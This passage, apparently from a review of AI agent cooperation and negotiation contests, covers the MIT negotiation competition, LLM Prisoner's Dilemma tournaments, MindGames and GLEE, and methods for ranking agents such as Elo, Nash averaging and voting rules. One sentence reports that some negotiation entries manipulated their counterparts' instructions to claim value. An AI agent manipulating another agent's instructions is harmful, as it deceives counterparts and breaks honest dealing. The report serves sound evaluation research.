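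Entrants first practised with the sale of a used lamp. The organisers then tested the prompts on an undisclosed case, the sale of a used table, so entrants could see whether their prompts worked only for lamps while they still had time to change them. For the prize round, entrants could practise with the lamp and with a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant, and the organisers warned them not to rely on the details of either. Concordia's participants, by contrast, discovered their drop in scores only in the final evaluation.

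The hidden cases were fairly mild tests of generalisation. A used table is much like a used lamp, and the prize round consisted of negotiations over the sale of a chair, between a landlord and tenant, and between a recruiter and job candidate. Only the job negotiation was a new kind of situation, and it also involved trade-offs among several issues, as the landlord case had.

The organisers judged agents by four criteria:

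- **Value claimed:** how much the agent gained for itself.
- **Value created:** how much the two sides gained in total.
- **Subjective value:** how satisfied the counterpart was with the negotiation.
- **Efficiency:** how few turns it took to reach an agreement.

Value creation matters when there is more than one issue. Suppose a landlord would gain 60 points from a long lease and 20 from a late moving date, while the tenant would gain 20 from a short lease and 60 from an early date. Splitting the difference on both issues gives each side 40 points, or 80 in total. If the landlord gets the long lease and the tenant gets the early date, each gets 60, or 120 in total. A contest that counts value created can reward an agent for finding the second deal, however the two sides divide the gains. Value created therefore measures mutual gains more directly than the scores that decided the Melting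 Pot and Concordia rankings.

### Warm and dominant agents

Vaccaro and colleagues used another language model to rate how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and dominance, such as assertiveness and self-interest. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. These were the main results:

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
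|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No clear difference |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear difference |
| Own points in all multi-issue negotiations | More | No clear difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Value created when there was a deal | No clear difference | Less |

Warm agents could score less per deal and still score more in total because they made more deals. For example, a cold agent that makes five deals in ten negotiations and averages 60 points per deal scores 300. A warm agent that makes eight deals in ten negotiations and averages 50 points per deal scores 400.

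Warm agents probably reached agreements in difficult negotiations where colder ones failed, and those deals may have had less to offer either side. Their lower figure per deal therefore doesn't prove that warmth makes an agent give away more. A fairer comparison would include only pairings in which both kinds of agent reached a deal.

The results also don't prove that warmth caused the success. People who wrote warm prompts may have been better negotiators in other ways. Rerunning the negotiations with the same prompts, changing only their tone, could settle this. Because every agent used GPT-4o-mini, the effect might also depend on how that model responds to friendly language.

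Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth with what Axelrod called niceness, but the two are quite different. A nice program is never the first to defect, while a warm agent uses friendly language and may still insist on a high price. In both contests, though, an entrant could win by reaching agreement often rather than by beating each partner.

The overall winner was prompted to prepare before negotiating by working out its aims, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep these plans private. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction.

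Some entries manipulated their counterparts' instructions. The one that claimed the most value this way did not win overall because its counterparts were among the least satisfied. It would have come first if the organisers had counted only an agent's own gains, as Concordia did.

The organisers also invited people to negotiate with the agents. People's ratings of how satisfying a negotiation was had a correlation of 0.54 with language models' ratings. This is encouraging for contests that rely on a model's ratings, but the correlation is far too weak for those ratings to replace human ones. By the time of the article, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 human negotiations per agent, or about 20,000 for some 200 agents. So there is not yet enough evidence to say whether the agents that did best with other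 agents also did best with people.

### Axelrod's game for models that have read Axelrod

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which language models played against classical strategies such as Tit for Tat, using Axelrod's payoffs. The first six tournaments began with two copies each of ten classical strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. High scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them over five phases.

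Before each move, the model received the rules, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after the current round. That chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. It matters because cooperation pays only if there is likely to be a future. We can calculate the expected points per match against Tit for Tat, ignoring a 30-round limit:

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
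|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less when matches were likely to end sooner, on 85% of moves when the chance of ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25% and only 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the opposite and cooperated on 96% of moves in the shortest matches. In that tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while OpenAI's model had died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that defects first, so by the end most players were defecting against one another and earning 1 point each per round.

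Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The contrast in the shortest matches is far too large to be luck, but the final numbers of copies are less certain. The rule for adding copies also hid moderate differences, because it multiplied a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average and then rounded. A strategy with two copies would normally keep both unless its score fell more than about 13% below average. In one tournament with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy.

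The models' survival is therefore weak evidence that they played well. By average score, they finished between fourth and ninth out of twelve in the six tournaments. In the seventh, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two. It cooperated 63% of the time after its partner exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three.

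Payne and Alloui-Cros acknowledge that the models had almost certainly read about this game in training. They argue that the models still reasoned about their moves, because random endings and unfamiliar opponents made it impossible to recall a winning sequence. But a model needs to remember only general advice from the literature on the game, such as to cooperate in long relationships and defect when the end is near.

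They also point out that the companies' models played differently even though they had presumably learned from the same books. This shows that the models had distinct styles, but those could come from how each company trained its model to behave.

The models' written explanations are somewhat better evidence. In one match, Gemini noticed that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, and used the pattern to predict the next move. In another, which had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it expected four rounds when the correct figure was 1.33. It then cited Tit for Tat's record of success and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the mistake as evidence that the written reasoning determined the move. If they are right, the model also applied the famous lesson of Tit for Tat to a match where it was wrong.

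A better test would change the game so that the famous advice fails. If exploiting a cooperator earned 8 points instead of 5, two players could average 4 points a round by taking turns exploiting each other, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. A model that worked from the payoffs might discover this, while one that relied on what it had read would probably cooperate. Organisers could also disguise the game as a story, as Concordia partly did with its reality show. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) kept the Prisoner's Dilemma but put the models into rival teams, which is less like the tournaments the models have read about.

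Whether this prior knowledge is a problem depends on what the organisers want to learn. If they want to know how a model will behave in repeated dealings, its knowledge of Axelrod's work is part of what they are testing, as it was for the people who entered his second tournament. But cooperation in such a famous game is weak evidence of how the model will act in situations nobody has written about.

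Models can also appear to beat Tit for Tat because of how researchers count success. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that models did at least as well as the best of the 240 classical strategies they played against. Part of the evidence is the number of matches won, but Tit for Tat can't win a match because it can never outscore its partner. The paper also contradicts itself about whether people or models adapt faster when an opponent changes strategy, so it can't settle that question.

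### Newer contests

The MindGames Challenge of 2025 drew many more entries than Concordia, with 944 agents from 76 teams. *MINDGAMES (2026)* describes its four games:

- **Colonel Blotto:** two players secretly divide troops among battlefields.
- **Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma:** players exchange messages before each choice.
- **Codenames:** two teams of two compete, and one member of each team gives the other one-word clues.
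- **Secret Mafia:** six players try to identify the hidden mafia members among them.

The organisers let teams choose their models, but created a separate division for openly available models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. This gave small teams a fair contest without preventing others from using the best models. Teams developed their agents on a public ladder, then submitted a final version they could not change. The organisers reset all ratings and required at least 30 games in each environment, or 50 in Secret Mafia.

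NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* describes the contest's aim as advancing agents' "cooperative intelligence", but the games mostly tested other things. Players can't both gain in Colonel Blotto, and an agent in Secret Mafia may need to deceive the others. Of the four games, the Prisoner's Dilemma comes closest to what Concordia tried to measure, but it shared a track with Colonel Blotto and Codenames, so an agent could do well overall in that track without being especially cooperative.

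Invalid moves also affected the challenge's rankings, a problem that earlier organisers had paid less attention to. A few models made an unusually large number of them in Secret Mafia, so an agent could rise in the ranking partly by surviving other players' errors. The organisers consider the Colonel Blotto and Prisoner's Dilemma rankings more trustworthy because errors distorted them less. Future organisers could publish a second ranking that excludes games in which an invalid move affected the result. A large difference between the two rankings would show that the first partly measured luck in opponents.

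The MindGames organisers released records of 29,571 games and a fixed set of reference agents, chosen from highly ranked small-model entries that rarely caused errors. Developers can test a new agent against the same opponents at any time, which makes progress easier to measure, as do the simple bots that Metaculus enters every season. But developers can also tune their agents to beat the reference set, so it would be a poor way to decide prizes in a later contest.

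The GLEE Competition was held in August 2026. According to *GLEE Competition*, the call for participation circulated by the Association for Computational Linguistics, entrants ran their agents live in games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion against other agents and human players. People could also compete themselves through a website. The main contest therefore included people, whereas the MIT competition tested agents with people separately.

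The leaderboard page, GLEE Competition, ranked each account once, by its best agent. Running several agents still improved an account's chance of a lucky rating, as on Chatbot Arena. The page also listed the organisers' own models by rating, without a rank or prize, so entrants could see whether their agents did better than a model anyone could use.

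## How should results be turned into a ranking when scores depend on opponents?

Concordia's organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts the chance that entrant *i* beats entrant *j* from their two ratings, *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ:

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance, whether the ratings are 1,600 and 1,500 or 600 and 500. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was. If the maximum change is set at 32 points, a common choice, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat.

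### When one number is not enough

Elo rates all entrants on a single scale, which assumes that an entrant who beats B will also beat anyone B beats. This assumption fails in rock, paper, scissors. Each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches whose results are certain.

Real programs can form such cycles too. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs. Three of the programs, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, formed a cycle. One AlphaGo version (V) used a network to judge positions, and the other (P) used a network to choose moves.

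| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| V against P | 70% | 41% |
| P against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against V | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues fixed this by giving each program two extra numbers that describe its place in a cycle, and the predictions became 72%, 98% and 55%. But an organiser can't rank entrants in a single order when each has three numbers, so better predictions don't determine who should come first.

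### Adding a copy

Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and C beats A 99% of the time. Each entrant wins half its matches on average. Now someone enters a copy of C, which wins half its matches against the original.

| Entrant | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 34% |
| B | 50% | 66% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of C | – | 50% |

B now leads and A is last, although nobody plays differently, because B has two opponents it beats and A has two it loses to. Elo ratings fitted to these results would put B about 179 points above A and predict that B beats A 74% of the time, even though A almost always beats B.

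Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when there is no cycle of agents that beat one another. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because most of the data on A and C comes from close matches against B.

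This can happen without cheating. Entrants in a cooperation contest may all adapt the same sample agent, and organisers may write several background agents that differ only in name.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose weighting opponents by how much they matter. They imagine a game in which two players each choose an entrant, at random if they like, with any probabilities. A player's payoff is the log-odds of their entrant winning, which is 0 for an even match and 4.6 for a 99% chance. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. An entrant's score is its average log-odds of winning against opponents drawn with the equilibrium probabilities.

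In the cycle, the equilibrium is to choose each of A, B and C a third of the time, and all three entrants score 0. When the copy of C is added, the method splits C's third into two sixths. A's score is then (1/3 × 4.6) − (1/6 × 4.6) − (1/6 × 4.6), which is still 0. Copies never change the scores. If one entrant beats all the others, it gets all the weight.

However, the weights can shift suddenly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a cycle and tie. If A has the tiny edge, A beats everyone, and B's score depends only on its matches against A. A few lucky matches between A and C could therefore move B from a tie for first to a clear last place.

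Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks, with an opponent who picks the hardest tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best programs, which suggested that the collection had too many games that suited programs. But Lanctot and colleagues object that the method may ignore most of the tasks, needs scores that are comparable between tasks, and is sensitive to which agents take part. An organiser who chose 14 scenarios for good reasons may not want the ratings to ignore ten of them.

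*Nash without Numbers* (2026) removes the need for comparable scores by grading each agent from one to four on each task, based on which quarter of the field it finished in. With these grades, the Atari program Rainbow came out strongest even when an adversary chose the games.

### Scenarios as voters

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter who ranks the entrants. Their illustration is an invented pentathlon, and these rankings would produce the results they describe:

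| | Archery | Basketball | Cycling | Swimming | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | C | C | B |
| 2nd | C | B | A | A | C |
| 3rd | B | C | B | B | A |

Under a points system, adding an entrant that has no chance of winning can change who wins. Suppose A, B and C compete in five events. C beats A in three and B in three, while A beats B in four. The Borda count, which here awards 2 points for first place and 1 for second, gives A and C 6 points each. Now add a copy of B that always finishes just behind B, and award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A then wins by 10 points to C's 9.

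Voting theorists have studied which rules avoid this. The table covers four of the nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues compare:

| Rule | Picks an entrant who beats every other one | Resists copies | If two sets of tasks agree on a winner, keeps that winner when they are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (counts pairings won) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs (settles the most lopsided pairings first) | Yes | Yes | No |
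| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No deterministic rule can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries avoids this limit by returning probabilities instead of a single winner. It finds the equilibrium of a game similar to the one in Nash averaging, but with vote margins as payoffs. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes how the same properties help when organisers pool feedback from different groups of users.

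Voting would have limited the effect of Melting Pot's extreme scores, but it doesn't count the size of a difference. An agent that earns slightly more than its rival in eight scenarios and wrecks the negotiations in the other six would win by eight votes to six. This is a serious drawback for a cooperation contest, where the worst failures may matter most.

### Do these methods suit mixed-motive games?

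Elo needs a winner for each comparison, and organisers can define one in two ways. The winner can be whichever of two partners earned more in a match they played together, but Tit for Tat can never win under that rule. Or it can be whichever of two agents earned more in the same scenario with the same partners. The second definition is far better for a cooperation contest, because an agent gains nothing merely from its partner's losses. However, the agent still gets no credit for leaving its partner better off.

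Nash averaging's guarantees hold only when one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, there can be many equilibria that give different scores, with no obvious way to choose among them. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first copy-resistant rating that works for any number of players and any payoffs. The method considers stable patterns of play, in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed strategy. Among these, it selects the one that makes the largest gain from switching as low as possible. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is zero or less.

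Marris and colleagues applied this to language models' results on 18 tasks. Four models tied for first because each was particularly good at something the others were not. A tie seems fair when no model is best at everything.

The method gives odd results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round with Axelrod's payoffs, the only stable pattern is mutual defection. Switching to cooperation would cost 1 point, so defection gets a rating of 0 and cooperation −1. Repeating the game helps less than one might expect. These are the points that the row player earns over ten rounds:

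| | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Both matching pairs are stable, since a player who switches alone from Tit for Tat to defection loses 16 points, and one who switches alone from defection to Tit for Tat loses 1. To make the weighted losses equal, the method puts 16/17 of the weight on mutual defection and 1/17 on mutual Tit for Tat. Both strategies then get a rating of −0.94, although two players who use Tit for Tat score three times as much as two who defect.

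This result is mathematically correct because the rating measures how well a strategy holds up among self-interested players, and constant defection holds up well among defectors. But the organisers of a cooperation contest want to know which strategies lead to the better outcome, so they would need to report each pattern's payoff as well as its stability.

### What the choice of method did in Concordia

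Smith and colleagues recalculated the Concordia results with three voting rules: the repeated version of maximal lotteries, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. They report that the top three agents stayed the same under every method. That is true of the final cross-play among six agents, where Taehun Cha's agent always came first, followed by fluffyagent and an agent based on loss aversion. The order below them did change, with In2AI's agent last by Elo but fourth under all three voting rules.

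It is not true of the earlier stage, in which all 25 entries and the rational agent played the held-out scenarios:

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| SSCT's "super agent" | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| Cha | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 |
| Loss aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| xaurish | 7 | 3 | 2 (tied) | 6 (tied) |

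The organisers used Elo to choose the five entries that reached cross-play. Ranked pairs would have excluded Cha's agent, which then could not have won the contest, and maximal lotteries would have excluded the loss-aversion agent. Only 24 Elo points separated second place from seventh, so small differences in how the methods work decided the order. When methods disagree this much, organisers could let more agents into the final.

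Agreement between the four methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four used the same matches. If Cha's agent was lucky in cross-play, that luck helped it under every method.

### How many matches does a ranking need?

Before their prize round, the organisers of MIT's negotiation competition, Vaccaro and colleagues, tested how many negotiations each agent needed to produce a reliable winner. They had results from 200 preliminary negotiations per agent, and drew from these at random to simulate 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes, from 5 to 5,000 negotiations per agent. Usually, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were enough to meet their target of the same agent winning at least 95% of the simulated competitions. They chose 200 so that every agent could meet every other.

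The number of matches needed depends on how close the leaders are. If two agents' scores vary from match to match with the same standard deviation, and the gap is the difference between their true averages, each needs about 5.4 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² matches for the better one to finish ahead 95% of the time. That is 135 matches if the gap is a fifth of the standard deviation, and 541 if it is a tenth. Halving the gap quadruples the number of matches, so a contest with closer leaders than MIT's would need many more than 200.

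Resampling can also make a lucky leader look secure. If two equally good agents have 200 results each, one will have a slightly higher average by luck, typically by a tenth of a standard deviation. If each simulated contest then draws 5,000 results at random, with replacement, from each agent's 200, the agent with the higher average will win almost every time. The test shows how consistently the leader would win if the observed results were exactly representative, which Vaccaro and colleagues state as an assumption.

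A larger omission is that the simulations kept the same opponents and the same scenario. Suppose the difference between two agents varies by 0.5 points from one partner to another, and by a further 1 point between matches with the same partner. These are the standard errors of the average difference:

| Partners | Matches with each | Total matches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.17 |
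| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.08 |

Playing fifty times as many matches against ten partners barely reduces the error, while meeting 200 different partners once each halves it. MIT's round-robin was well designed in this respect. An organiser with few partners should resample the partners and scenarios as well as the matches, which would give a wider but more realistic margin of error.

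### Would anyone switch to the winner?

Resampling partners draws only on the mix of programs that entered. Researchers who study negotiation and trading contests have asked what would happen if entrants could see the results and switch to any strategy in the field. A program that scores well by exploiting weak opponents may then become less common, as the Harrington program did in Axelrod's simulation.

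Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, examined how players would switch strategies in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which programs bargained in pairs against a deadline. They imagined eight players who could each use any of the eight finalists' strategies, which gives 6,435 possible line-ups. Starting from each line-up, they repeatedly made the single switch that would gain a player most, until nobody could gain by switching or the line-ups began to repeat. They could calculate the scores without running every line-up, because each player's score is an average over pairs and there are only 64 ordered pairs of strategies. An end point deserves more weight when more of the starting line-ups lead to it.

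Baarslag and colleagues conclude that the most adaptive strategies were robust against different opponents but did not necessarily win. They measured how much each finalist conceded, which helps explain why. Against a program that conceded steadily, the winner, HardHeaded, conceded the least of the finalists, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no concessions) to 1 (complete surrender). Finalists that conceded less to that program tended to earn more, and differences in concession accounted for 86% of the variation in earnings. Against a program that never conceded, agents that conceded more tended to earn slightly more, because the alternative was no deal. HardHeaded's approach therefore works best in a field with many opponents that concede.

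*A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, the runner-up in the series' 2014 contest, did worse than every other agent in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. Both conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which one hurt it. MiCRO, by contrast, did better in later tests than in its first contest. It is a simple strategy that makes the smallest possible concession each time its partner makes a new offer, and it doesn't try to learn about the partner. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) reports that it came ninth of 19 in 2022, but that a later switching analysis found it formed the best equilibrium of all the submitted agents. It entered again in 2023 and came second of 15. One case proves little, but here the switching analysis predicted the next result better than the official ranking did.

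The Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game is harder to analyse because six agents interact at once. Each runs a computer manufacturer for 220 simulated days, buying parts and competing for customers. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) simplified the problem by assigning one strategy to each pair of agents, which reduced the possible line-ups drawn from six strategies from 462 to 56. The analysis still required more than 12,000 games, each occupying seven processors for an hour.

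They also reduced the effect of luck by adjusting each agent's profit for how many computers customers wanted in that game. Demand accounted for 35% of the variation in average profits between games in the 2005 tournament and 46% in 2006. Cooperation contests could similarly adjust scores for chance events that their software records, such as pub closures in a Concordia scenario.

For the 2005 agents, Jordan and colleagues found no line-up in which every player did best by keeping its strategy. Every agent did poorly among many copies of itself, including TacTex, the top scorer in both years. If everyone used TacTex, a player could raise its profit by at least 4.4 million by switching to another strategy. TacTex deserved to win against a varied field, but it would be a mistake to recommend it to everyone. The tournament version may have adapted better than the simulated one, because it could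 carry lessons from one game to the next and the simulated one could not.

A strategy that everyone would switch to may still be bad for the group. In the 2003 game, agents rushed to order parts on the first day. Jordan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis, which found that this rush was roughly an equilibrium and that it destroyed the manufacturers' profits. When one agent, Deep Maize, blocked the early orders, a new equilibrium formed in which all the agents earned more. An organiser who rated entrants only by stability could have favoured the agents that joined the rush. Recording total profits as well would have shown the value of blocking it.

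### Partners from outside the field

All of these analyses recombine strategies that somebody entered. People are a more demanding test, because they may behave like none of the entrants.

Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for each soup they serve. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with people. Agents trained with a program imitating human players generally did better with people, although they had looked weaker in tests with copies. A contest that scored agents only among their own copies would therefore have favoured the wrong ones. The drop probably came from overfitting to copies rather than from conflicting interests, since both cooks share the same score. For example, if two copies always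 walk clockwise round the kitchen, neither learns what to do when a partner comes the other way.

Later work has narrowed the gap by training agents with more variety, without data from human players. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with many different partners, including half-trained versions that stood in for less skilled players. It scored better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred working with it. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues reported that varying the kitchen can also work. Their agents trained with only one partner but in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens, and they cooperated better with people than agents from competing methods did. A fixed routine is of little use when the kitchen changes every time, so these agents probably had to learn to watch what their partner was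 doing.
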